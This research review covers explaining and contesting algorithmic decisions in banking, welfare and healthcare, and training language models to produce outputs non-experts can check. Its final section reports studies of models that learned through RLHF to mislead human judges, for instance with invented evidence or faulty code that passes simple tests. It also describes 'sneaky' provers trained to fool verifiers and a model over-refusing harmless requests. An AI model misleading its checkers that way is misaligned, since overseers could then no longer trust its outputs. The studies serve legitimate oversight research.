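Clinicians can check whether a patient has understood by using teach-back, in which they ask the patient to restate the explanation in their own words. If something is missing or wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again. The clinician presents this as a check on how well they explained, so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

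Patients forget 40 to 80 percent of medical information immediately after a consultation, and nearly half of what they remember may be inaccurate, according to earlier research cited in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (Mayer, Swysen and colleagues, 2026). Studies of teach-back, in which patients explain the information in their own words, have generally found that patients in ordinary care know more afterwards, though the evidence that their health improves is less consistent. For decisions that AI has influenced, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, propose telling patients what the system added, whether it changed the proposed plan and how a professional reviewed the result. They haven't tested this framework in practice, but clinicians could use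 teach-back to check whether patients understood those points.

A banker could try it with the refused customer by saying, "I want to be sure I explained this properly. What will you tell your family?" The customer might answer that the bank refused her because she earns $42,000 and needs $47,000. The banker would then know to repeat that the $47,000 figure holds only if nothing else changes.

In ordinary teach-back, the banker compares the customer's account with what she remembers saying. If she left out a condition, a perfect restatement will leave it out too. To catch this, she could use the note to check the customer's account of the result, the main reasons, the degree of certainty and the next step. If an office recorded which of these four points customers most often got wrong, designers would know which part of the note to rewrite.

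Designers can't count on one wording to suit everyone. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), laypeople rated six styles of explanation, and the best one depended on the person and the situation. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), members of the public and medical students received explanations of cancer-risk predictions, and the format often mattered more than the content. Testing with simulated clients wouldn't be a good substitute for asking real ones. When Bean and colleagues had language models play patients, the models identified relevant conditions 61 percent of the time, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

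### What makes a decision seem fair

Someone can understand a refusal and still think it unfair. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, showed 267 people a story in which an AI system turned down a loan application. The versions varied in whether they included an explanation, a human expert overseeing the system, and a right of appeal.

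Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a right of appeal made them rate the process as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on the process rating. Ratings of overall fairness were more closely related to ratings of the process than to ratings of the information. Even a right of appeal didn't convince people that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for voice was −1.84 without a right of appeal and between −0.81 and −0.65 with one.

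*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which clear, individual reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

The 223 participants in Yurrita Semperena's second experiment did value human involvement. In this experiment, a city looked for illegal holiday rentals using software that either decided alone or flagged cases for an official to decide. Participants rated the arrangement with an official as more capable and better-intentioned, and those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also rated the process as fairer. Yurrita Semperena suggests that the results may differ from those of the loan experiment because the official made the final decision, while the loan expert only supervised. The two experiments also measured people's views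 differently, which could explain some of the difference.

Neither experiment included someone who merely delivers the decision, as the bankers do. Mayer and colleagues came closest when they gave 163 healthy volunteers simulated bad medical news. The news came from a human doctor, in person or by video, or from a chatbot or avatar that participants believed was an AI doctor. All groups recalled about the same amount when asked open questions (39 to 43 percent). Participants who spoke to a human reported more stress. The researchers didn't ask whether the news or its delivery seemed fair.

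AI advice may also affect how people see the person who delivers it. In the patient survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, AI involvement didn't change how likely patients said they were to follow advice, but they had less trust in clinicians who used AI to make predictions.

If people value a human because the human can decide, a refusal should seem little fairer when it comes from a banker who can't change it. Customers might still judge it more kindly if they wrongly assume that the banker made the decision. Researchers could test this by having bankers deliver the same refusal with and without saying they can't change it.

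## Giving staff the means to challenge an output

A customer who understands why a bank refused her may see that the reason is wrong. If the banker tells her that the refusal was based on an assumed income of $42,000, she can reply that she earns another $6,000 from a second job, but this helps only if the banker can act on it.

### From a doubt to a changed decision

To challenge an output successfully, someone has to notice a problem, find grounds for objecting, record what the system didn't take into account, reach a person who can change the result, and learn the outcome. The output has to include information that helps with each step.

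| Step | What the output needs to supply | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a problem | The recorded facts behind the decision, with their dates | An error in the record stays hidden. |
| Find grounds | The real reasons, and the rule they fall under | The customer can say only that she disagrees. |
| Record missing context | A place to add facts in ordinary words, which a reviewer will read | The banker knows about the second job, but nobody who decides does. |
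| Reach someone who can change the result | A named person or team, a deadline and a list of documents | The complaint goes to someone who can only repeat the refusal. |
| Learn the outcome | A written answer for both the customer and the banker | The banker can't tell which objections are worth making. |

A challenge can fail at any of these five steps. If four in five justified challenges survived each step, about a third would survive them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Better explanations help mainly with the first two steps, so on their own they may change few decisions.

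### What counts as grounds

Huang and Grote define contestability as information that an affected person can use as grounds to demand that an institution revoke its decision. They use "revoke" broadly, to include reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, while overturning the decision may take stronger evidence. A bank could therefore let its branch staff trigger reviews without letting them approve loans.

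Counterfactual explanations sometimes meet this standard. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs because of an algorithm that used personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. His case could work only if a better test score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the score and had little bearing on the job, and reports from previous jobs helped him do so. Another applicant with the same score but no such reports could receive the same explanation and have no case.

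Huang and Grote also invent a patient, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the model is wrong in his case, but only if he knows enough medicine to connect his disorder to the rating.

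Many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same refusal. An applicant might have got an interview if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The explanation about experience would help him next time, but only the one about race gives him grounds for a challenge. An employer that wants to avoid a dispute can truthfully tell him only about the experience.

Giving people every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical. A model might select a white man for interview but reject an otherwise identical applicant who is white but not a man, or a man but not white, so a thorough check has to cover combinations of characteristics. With *n* characteristics, each with one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 3 for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

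Huang and Grote would therefore let affected people put their own "what if" questions to the model. The number of questions would need a limit, because unlimited questions might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A caseworker would help choose the questions. Huang and Grote compare this to a doctor treating an unexplained headache, where the patient knows his own habits but the doctor knows which ones to ask about. A caseworker who heard about Behm's illness and his job reports could suggest testing the personality score.

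### Testing the argument

The refused borrower's case supports Huang and Grote's doubts about relying on a single counterfactual, which can fail to reveal an error in the record. They recommend confirming the recorded facts with the person, which doesn't use up any questions.

Huang and Grote's proposal is weaker against indirect discrimination. If a model doesn't use race as an input, changing the applicant's race to white in a test can't change the result. The model may still use postcode, which can stand in for race in a segregated city. A caseworker could test a different postcode, but would then need evidence about who lives where. They acknowledge the problem of stand-ins but concentrate on individual cases.

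It is also unclear who should employ the caseworker. Huang and Grote describe the relationship between the institution and the affected person as adversarial, because the institution may prefer its errors to stay hidden. Yet they want the caseworker to know the model and previous disputes well, and the people who know them best usually work for the institution. A charity's caseworker would be more independent but would need access to the model. Institutions could give advocates that access under confidentiality rules, though this would cost money and raise the same worries about trade secrets as other explanations do.

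Huang and Grote assume, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. When an official makes the final decision, the affected person also needs to know how the official used the output, because an official can decide badly from a sound prediction or make up for a poor one. Huang and Grote's case is philosophical, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable. But the idea of testing several changes does match what one American loan officer designed when researchers asked what would help him explain refusals.

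### Decisions as claims that people can attack

Even the right counterfactual describes only what would change the result, not the reasoning that connects the facts to the decision. The person may want to dispute that reasoning. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) propose using computational argumentation to show it. This method represents a decision as a set of claims, some of which attack or support others, and uses fixed rules to work out which claims stand.

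Their example is a lender that requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. A feature list would tell an applicant that her career break counted against her. The rule itself shows her that the lender treats every break alike, so if hers was parental leave, she can object to that. Her dispute might contain four claims:

1. The lender should refuse the loan, because her career break means she hasn't been in continuous employment.
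2. Her break was parental leave, which shouldn't count as an interruption. (This attacks claim 1.)
3. Her file contains no proof of parental leave. (This attacks claim 2.)
4. A letter from her employer confirms the leave. (This attacks claim 3.)

Under one common set of rules, a claim stands if nothing attacks it or if every claim attacking it has fallen. A claim falls if a standing claim attacks it. Nothing attacks claim 4, so it stands and claim 3 falls. Claim 2 then stands and the refusal falls. Without the letter, claim 3 would stand, claim 2 would fall and the refusal would stand.

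An adviser reading this would know that the applicant needs a letter from her employer. To uphold the refusal, a reviewer would have to answer the letter or explain why parental leave should count, and couldn't just repeat that she had a career break.

The method doesn't settle whether parental leave should count. If the lender replies that its policy covers all breaks, the dispute is then about the policy rather than her case. Leofante and colleagues distinguish between contesting a result, the reasoning behind it and the model as a whole. They also expect the system to correct itself after a successful challenge, in this case by adding an exception for parental leave.

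This is easy with three written rules and much harder with a neural network. Someone has to produce a set of claims that matches what the network does. If the claims aren't faithful, an applicant can win an argument about reasons that had no effect on her refusal. Leofante and colleagues call for faithful explanations and say that complete systems of this kind still need considerable engineering. Meanwhile, an institution could use the same structure on a paper form, with each objection next to the evidence and the reply.

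### An interface for social counsellors

Social counsellors help people dispute decisions about benefits, so they are well placed to judge what a tool for challenges should contain. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude and colleagues worked with counsellors to design an interface for a system that detects welfare fraud. They did this in three stages:

1. They analysed what information counsellors need in order to understand and contest the system's results.
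2. They turned those needs into requirements for what the interface should do and how easy it should be to use.
3. They designed and evaluated interfaces that met the requirements, beginning with simple mock-ups and moving on to detailed ones.

Counsellors gave priority to information about procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions. Most research on explanations focuses on the model, but a counsellor who knows which factor raised a client's fraud score still can't help if she misses the deadline or writes to the wrong office.

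The tools for exploring predictions resemble the "what if" questions that Huang and Grote recommend. Schmude and colleagues also found that conversational explanations let counsellors ask about whatever mattered in the case. Explanations could help them find reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with the client. Human intervention remained crucial, since a dispute involves the counsellor, the client and the agency, and an interface can't negotiate between them.

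The counsellors wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and, with good reason, sensitive to how the information might affect clients emotionally. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes how fraud-detection algorithms in several countries have wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt, lost their jobs or suffered psychological trauma. A client who has been wrongly accused may struggle to read a list of "risk factors" about her family as neutral information.

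Earlier interviews suggest that what a client wants to know first may depend on how risky they think the system is. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) summarises a study in which 24 people without technical knowledge could ask anything about one of two systems, an algorithm for job seekers or a health wristband. People who thought the system was risky asked mainly about its purpose and consequences, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. In another of Schmude's studies, with 30 people, those who felt personally affected by the job-seeker algorithm relied more on emotional ways of understanding it, such as empathy and self-reflection.

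An interface could begin with what the result means, for example that the system has selected the file for a check and nobody has found fraud. It could then give the deadline and the client's options, followed by the factors behind the score. It should include those factors even if they might distress the client, because one of them may be an error that, once corrected, clears her. The counsellor can choose when to raise them.

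To find out whether such an interface gets more wrong accusations overturned, researchers would have to compare real disputes with and without it.

### When a reason for refusal isn't enough

People also need practical help and confidence to contest a decision. Karusala and colleagues studied housing and land services and spoke to 44 people, 29 near Chennai and 15 around Boston, including officials, applicants and applicants' helpers. The obstacles they describe would remain if an algorithm made the decisions.

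An immigrant from El Salvador who applied for housing in Boston won her appeal after the housing authority denied her priority status. She told the researchers afterwards, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager had understood the reason and guided her through the appeal, so the explanation worked because it reached someone who could use it. Even so, the applicant said she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anyone.

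Tenants who understood the reason often didn't know how to answer it. One lawyer described tenants who apologised at a hearing about losing their housing and promised that it wouldn't happen again. He would instead tell the authority, for example, that the tenant was being treated for anxiety and depression and that her doctor would review her medication, which is evidence that the problem won't recur. Another lawyer said that tenants often had good legal defences without knowing it, such as the right to have rules adjusted for a disability. Agencies aren't supposed to require the exact legal term, but using it could prompt them to help.

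Near Chennai, many applicants belonged to the Irula, an Indigenous community, and were seeking free land deeds. Officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application. Coordinators from a local charity, who were Irula themselves, told families to keep dated copies and asked officials to sign them at each follow-up meeting. The signed copies proved that families had applied and that someone had followed up. If officials still didn't respond, the charity's lawyer could petition the state's high court to force a decision.

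Karusala and colleagues call this kind of help "accompaniment", a term from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer for medical care that also includes solidarity with patients and help with problems such as money. Helpers learn from the person instead of assuming they know best, and keep going until that person considers the task finished. By contrast, the housing authority's certified letters proved that staff had tried to make contact, but one official wondered whether people received them. A colleague waited a few extra days before sending refusals to homeless shelters, where people didn't check their post regularly.

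Human review doesn't remove the need for such help. According to Harvard CRCS, applicants may not be able to speak in a way that convinces the reviewer, and in India officials might ignore them.

Karusala and colleagues suggest several ways for institutions to share the burden. In a refusal, an institution could list common defences and the kinds of context that have helped other people. It could ask applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them, and let them name a case manager who also receives their letters. It could also ask for more information before refusing someone whose result is close to the cut-off. The housing authority already wrote to applicants before rejecting them because of a criminal record, but few replied, so inviting applicants to add context is unlikely to be enough unless someone follows up.

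The study shows how intermediaries make challenges possible, but not how often people succeed without them. Charity workers and lawyers helped recruit many participants, so the participants were probably more likely to have support than applicants generally.

### Real and nominal review

A challenge goes to a reviewer, who may do little more than confirm the original decision. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines what gives reviewers real influence over consumer loan decisions in Germany. The team held a discussion with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, researchers and staff from a credit agency and the financial regulator.

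The lenders' software gives each application a traffic-light rating. Green means branch staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system can't give a clear recommendation, so a risk analyst examines the application. The analyst can consider further information and decide largely independently of the software.

Züger and colleagues recommend this use of yellow lights in other fields. It directs human review to cases where the system is uncertain, but it can't catch errors that the system makes with confidence. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the rating system would treat him as having no income and always reject him. Only a person who knew about the payment could see the mistake, so staff need to be able to send a red case for review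 themselves. Asking for more information only when a result is close to the cut-off would also miss this man.

Staff in these banks had fairly strong authority. They could handle unusual cases manually, as one did with a home loan for parents on parental leave. But interviewees had reason to stress human control, since European law restricts fully automated decisions. The researchers relied on interviews and didn't measure how often analysts departed from the software's recommendations.

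Staff were less well informed. Online application forms had no free-text field, so customers couldn't describe circumstances that didn't fit the boxes. Some staff also overestimated the software, calling it AI although managers said it followed fixed rules. Analysts may hesitate to contradict a system they think has learned from millions of cases. If they know it applies a simple rule about income, they can ask whether the rule fits. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved.

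A loan reviewer whose bonus depends on the total amount lent has a reason to approve more loans, while one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts is safer being cautious. Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may also be less willing to depart from the recommendation. A bank can see when an approved borrower defaults, but not when a rejected applicant would have repaid, so reviewers are more likely to hear about mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals.

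What a reviewer can do depends on how much time they have. Someone with 60 files to review in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to reread the system's reasons but hardly enough to phone an employer about a missing payslip. Züger and colleagues don't include time among the factors they identified, although they cite earlier research on workload and stress.

If reviewers overturn few decisions, this could mean that the system is accurate or that they aren't really checking its outputs. Including test files with known errors would be a better way to tell whether reviewers catch mistakes.

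### One case or a pattern

Correcting one refusal does not change the rule that produced it. If a lender approves one parent's loan after an appeal but keeps treating parental leave as an interruption, every other parent has to make the same argument.

Huang and Grote point out that evidence about one person can't settle a dispute about a group. An applicant who would have got an interview had he been white has grounds to contest his rejection, but his case doesn't prove that the model disadvantages his group overall. Conversely, a model can produce similar results for every group and still treat one person unfairly.

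Intermediaries are often the first to suspect a pattern because they meet many affected people. Suppose that 8 of the 12 clients who see a counsellor about being accused of fraud are single parents, and that single parents make up 30 percent of benefit recipients. If the system flagged people regardless of family type and the 12 were a random sample, the chance of seeing 8 or more single parents would be about 1 percent. But if the counsellor's charity specialises in single parents and they make up 60 percent of its clients, she should expect about 7 even if the system ignores family type. She needs the agency's figures on how many people in each group it checked and how many it flagged to tell whether the system is biased or her clients are unusual.

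Karusala and colleagues met a Boston-area lawyer who was building a case about an algorithm that landlords used to screen tenants. It seemed to reject some people for no good reason, including people with housing vouchers. The lawyer worked with housing charities to find people who had been rejected and helped them with their individual cases. The team could then investigate why the algorithm had rejected them, which kinds of application it accepted, and whether the landlords and the screening company responded to appeals.

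Collective pressure can also win exceptions without changing the rule. Near Chennai, a woman whose husband had disappeared couldn't get a widow's card because she had no death certificate. After she and others in the same position protested, the district's senior official issued the cards. Karusala and colleagues couldn't say whether such exceptions became policy. In the Boston area, by contrast, legal advocates used public consultations to shorten how far back housing authorities check criminal records, which helped applicants who had never appealed.

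*Contestable AI by Design*, a framework for building systems that people can dispute, treats contestability more broadly than Huang and Grote do. It covers safeguards during development and oversight by third parties as well as appeals against individual decisions. Disputes about patterns need that wider scope because a reviewer who handles single cases usually can't change the model.

Schmude warns that contestation can overload public institutions. Changing a faulty rule once would reduce that load by making hundreds of similar appeals unnecessary. To find such rules, an institution has to record the reason for every successful challenge in a searchable form. Züger and colleagues found that how a lender documents and analyses errors affects whether its system improves and how willing staff are to follow the system.

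### Does easy override bring back human bias?

Rules and software became attractive partly because officials had treated similar people differently. The German interviews show this danger remains. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a business because another company in its sector had once defaulted. A researcher had heard of a lender that would reject a loan if an employee had a bad feeling about it, even when everything else looked good. HIIG, the Berlin institute behind the credit study, says automation reduces such subjective influences, while people can correct for circumstances the rules overlook.

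Human discretion doesn't always widen disparities, since child welfare staff in Allegheny County narrowed a racial gap that the scores alone would have produced. Rambjer (2025) asks under what conditions human discretion can improve on an algorithm's recommendations. One condition follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that staff approve some applicants whom the system refused, and that a share *q* of these approvals turn out to be right. If a wrong approval does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, overriding the system helps on average when

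*q* > *c*(1 − *q*), or *q* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

For a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns from a good loan, overrides help only if more than 80 percent of them are right. For a benefits office that considers feeding an eligible family four times as important as avoiding a wrong payment, they help if more than 20 percent are right. Making overrides equally easy everywhere could therefore be reckless in one institution and too restrictive in another. The calculation includes only total gains and losses, so it wouldn't reveal that staff were making exceptions mainly for people like themselves.

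Much of the objection applies to letting one employee change a result alone. Huang and Grote's two standards of evidence suggest a safer arrangement, in which staff can easily trigger a review but a second person needs stronger evidence to overturn the decision. The employee would have to cite a specific error, such as a wrong income figure or a severance payment the system didn't count. "We've had a default in that sector before" wouldn't qualify. The institution could then compare successful challenges across branches and groups of customers, and turn a repeated exception into a rule for everyone.

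Staff who must provide evidence may drop a justified challenge if the form takes half an hour. The second person may also share the first one's prejudices. Records at least let an auditor look for both problems, which is harder when an employee acts on an unrecorded bad feeling about an applicant.

This arrangement doesn't ensure that everyone gets the same chance to have a decision challenged. A housing officer near Boston sent translated letters to applicants if she happened to know they didn't speak English. She was being helpful, but applicants she had never met didn't get translations. Bankers who ask about missing income only when a customer seems trustworthy would create the same inequality, even if reviewers judged every challenge fairly. Showing the question about other income on the screen for every refused applicant would make the banker's impression of the customer matter less.

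## Training models to give outputs that non-experts can check

A banker can question an income figure only if the output shows it. A designer can ensure this with a fixed template. When a language model writes the explanation, the content depends largely on what its developers rewarded during training. They usually reward answers that people like or that are correct, but they could also reward legibility, or how easily a less capable reader can check an output.

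### How approval can reward convincing mistakes

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of a wrong answer because it is well argued, training makes answers like it more common.

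Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having models answer questions about long stories and write programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 people to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

In the story task, training with a reward model based on ordinary chatbot ratings raised approval by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy. People accepted 46.7 percent of wrong answers before training and 70.2 percent afterwards. The trained models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to run.

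Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the setup may explain much of the result. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. The chatbot was given too little of each story to work out the answer to about 87 percent of the questions. When the researchers gave both models the full story and used a newer chatbot, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and did so without the human judges.

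Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the faulty reward model had much the same limitation as a benefits client who rates a chatbot's answer. The client hasn't read the policy manual, so he can judge only whether the answer sounds right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has already led commercial systems to mislead people. An agency that trained its chatbot on ratings from clients or hurried staff would run the same risk. If people prefer more confident answers, the training might also discourage two-sided explanations.

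### Prover-verifier games

Another approach is to reward a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes a solution, and a weaker model (the verifier) estimates whether it is right. The prover can be helpful or sneaky, and a sneaky prover tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used one model for both roles and told it each time which to play.

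The ideal result of the game has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always produces a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those designed to fool it.

The verifier's job is to accept right solutions and reject wrong ones, which is also what appropriate reliance means for staff. Real models do this only approximately.

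Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier. In the helpful role the solution must be right, and in the sneaky role it must be wrong.
3. Developers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

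In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge solutions to school maths problems with known answers. They allowed 45 seconds for each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. A model trained only to get answers right began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

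After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover solved more problems than it had before training, and people could judge its solutions about as well as its earlier ones. But it gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

The main human study included wrong solutions that the helpful prover had produced by accident, which is the kind of error an office would mostly face. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot with 10 people, who saw the training rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or become tired.

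Legibility also differs from faithfulness. A legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is right, even if it doesn't show how the model reached it. A model could learn to write refusals that are easy to check against a bank's policy but leave out the factor that caused the refusal.

Short text can also be hard to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models increasingly long portions of the reasoning from 12 stronger models and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Magistral-Small's reasoning was among the shortest and helped the small models least. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped. More accurate models tended to help less, but the relationship was loose (correlation of −0.39), and the most helpful model, Kimi-K2-Thinking,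 was also among the most accurate.

### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite its working to be readable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. They trained a solver only to be correct and then kept it fixed. A translator learned to rewrite the solver's working for a small verifier while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which had access to the right answer, learned to argue for a different one.

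The trained solver answered 57.0 percent of 1,024 test problems correctly, and 56.9 percent of the translated answers were correct. Kim and Lee's version of the standard game reached only 22.3 percent accuracy.

The translator was almost certain to preserve accuracy, because its instructions included the solver's final answer and required it to end with that answer. The low figure for the standard game is less informative because that model had to write its proof without first working out the answer, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be a main cause of the gap. They report a smaller gap in the original experiment, about 60 percent against 80 percent.

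Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker condition than requiring it to give the solver's real reasons, because a translator could meet it with an argument the solver never used.

The translator learns by writing four versions of each solution, which the verifier scores. The reward for each version takes three steps to calculate:

1. Convert the verifier's score *v* to log-odds, ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)).
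2. Subtract the average for the four versions and divide by their standard deviation. The result, *v*′, is positive for versions that are more convincing than average.
3. Give a reward of −2 to any version that changes the solver's answer or has a *v*′ of zero or less. Give each remaining version *v*′ if the solver was right and −*v*′ if it was wrong.

The sneaky translator receives *v*′ for a wrong answer that is more convincing than average and −2 for anything else.

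Suppose the verifier scores the four versions 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and all four keep the solver's answer. The log-odds are 2.20, 0.85, 0 and −0.85, with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.12. The first version's *v*′ is therefore (2.20 − 0.55) ÷ 1.12, or about 1.47.

| Verifier's score | Normalised value *v*′ | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
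| 0.9 | 1.47 | 1.47 | −1.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | −0.49 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.3 | −1.24 | −2 | −2 |

Training compares each reward with the average of the other three. When the solver is right, the differences are 2.71, 1.11, −1.91 and −1.91, so the translator learns to write more like the two convincing versions.

When the solver is wrong, the differences are −0.04, 1.56, −0.76 and −0.76. The rule most encourages the version that scored 0.7, which is still fairly convincing, and discourages the two least convincing versions, although one of them may have made the solver's mistake easiest to see. A rule meant to expose mistakes could use −*v*′ for every version of a wrong answer, which would give the last version the highest reward (1.24). Kirchner and colleagues used a similar flat penalty because putting convincingness first made their training work better, so changing the rule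 might make training less stable.

Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translations, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt it. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the translator wrote that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 126, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two figures but gave the answer as 126. The working is almost identical, so a reader can tell which answer is right only by doing the addition. This is one example, but Kim and Lee chose it to show how the translations had improved.

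The arrangement could still suit a bank. The underwriting system would be the solver and stay unchanged, while a translator would write the note for staff. The penalty for changing the answer is appropriate here because the note has to report the system's actual decision, even if it was wrong. The translator would also need a record of how the system reached that decision, since an underwriting model doesn't write out its working in words.

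### Explanations that let others predict the model

An explanation can also help staff predict what the system will do next. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe its own behaviour accurately. They ask it how it handles a type of request and, separately, give it a request of that type. A judge scores whether the description fits the response. Training can then change either the description or the behaviour so that the two match.

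The first test of this method used imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model had learned to produce realistic series of flips for every coin, but for many it couldn't state the chance of heads. After training with this method, the chances it gave for ten coins left out of that training matched its own flips much more closely (R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match).

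The second test used written rules about which requests the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would refuse. An outside model used each rule to write requests that Llama would refuse according to that rule. Before training adjusted the rules, Llama refused only 36 percent of these requests. Afterward, it refused 92 percent and still answered nearly all the requests that it would answer according to the rules.

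Changing the behaviour instead made the model safer. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test fell from 15 to 0.5 percent. But the model also refused 10 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent, and the rules became less useful for predicting its behaviour.

For a bank, the first approach would mean giving staff a plain rule for predicting which applications the system will refuse. This would help the banker who wanted to know which "levers" to pull, and the bank could test the rule by asking her to predict the system's decisions on ten new applications. The second approach would change the lending system to follow the rule that staff give customers. That could be fairer, but it would also change who gets a loan, so the bank would have to treat it as a policy decision.

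A rule can predict decisions well and still give the wrong reason for them. If applicants with large debts also tend to move house often, a rule about debt will predict most refusals even when the moves are the actual cause. To find such errors, a developer would have to test the rule on applicants with large debts who have never moved, and on applicants who move often but owe nothing.

Pres and colleagues found that, without safeguards, the model often settled on saying it followed the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and so predicts very little. They then asked for specific conditions and used several judges with conflicting ethical views, who would probably interpret a vague rule differently. All the judges and predictors were models, so the study doesn't show whether the rules help people.

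### What an objective for relay would need

In all these methods, the model that checks or uses the text reads it directly, but a customer usually hears a banker's version. The following design would train a model to write notes that stay accurate when retold. It is hypothetical, although existing work covers parts of it.

Training would use old case files with some errors added on purpose, such as a missing second job. For each file:

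1. The model writes a note for staff from the recorded facts and the details of how the system reached its decision.
2. A simulated worker reads the note, loses access to it, and explains the decision in a few sentences.
3. A simulated customer, who knows the true facts of her life but hasn't seen the note, hears the explanation. As in teach-back, she says what the decision was, why it was made, how certain the system is and what she will do next.
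4. A grader compares her answers with the file and checks each reason in the note by changing that fact alone and seeing whether the system's estimate moves.

A simple reward could be

*R* = *u* − *f* − 2*a* − *d*.

Here *u* is the share of questions the customer answers correctly, and *f* is the share of the note's reasons that fail the grader's check. If she accepts a wrong decision, *a* is 1, and if she disputes a right one, *d* is 1; both are otherwise 0. The weights are illustrative, but *a* counts double because a customer who accepts a wrong refusal may never learn of the error.

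For example, the simulated worker might pass on a fluent rationale to the refused borrower whose record leaves out her second job. She knows that the bank refused her and that her debts counted, but she doesn't know how certain the system is, and she plans to pay off her debts instead of checking the income on her record. She has answered two of the four questions correctly and accepted a wrong decision. If the note's reasons pass the check, the reward is 0.5 − 0 − 2 − 0 = −1.5.

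With the note that shows the customer's recorded income, the simulated worker might still forget to mention the uncertainty. But the customer notices the missing job and disputes the refusal, so the reward is 0.75. If training measured only the customer's understanding, the rewards for the two notes would differ by 0.25, compared with 2.25 under the full rule.

The proportion of wrong decisions in the training cases matters as much as the weights. If 10 percent of the decisions are wrong, notes that persuade everyone to accept incur an average penalty of 0.2 per case (0.1 × 2), while notes that make everyone object incur 0.9. Training could then favour persuasive notes. If half the decisions are wrong, the penalties become 1.0 and 0.5. In both cases, notes that let customers tell right decisions from wrong ones would incur no penalty. Kirchner and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions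 when they trained their verifier.

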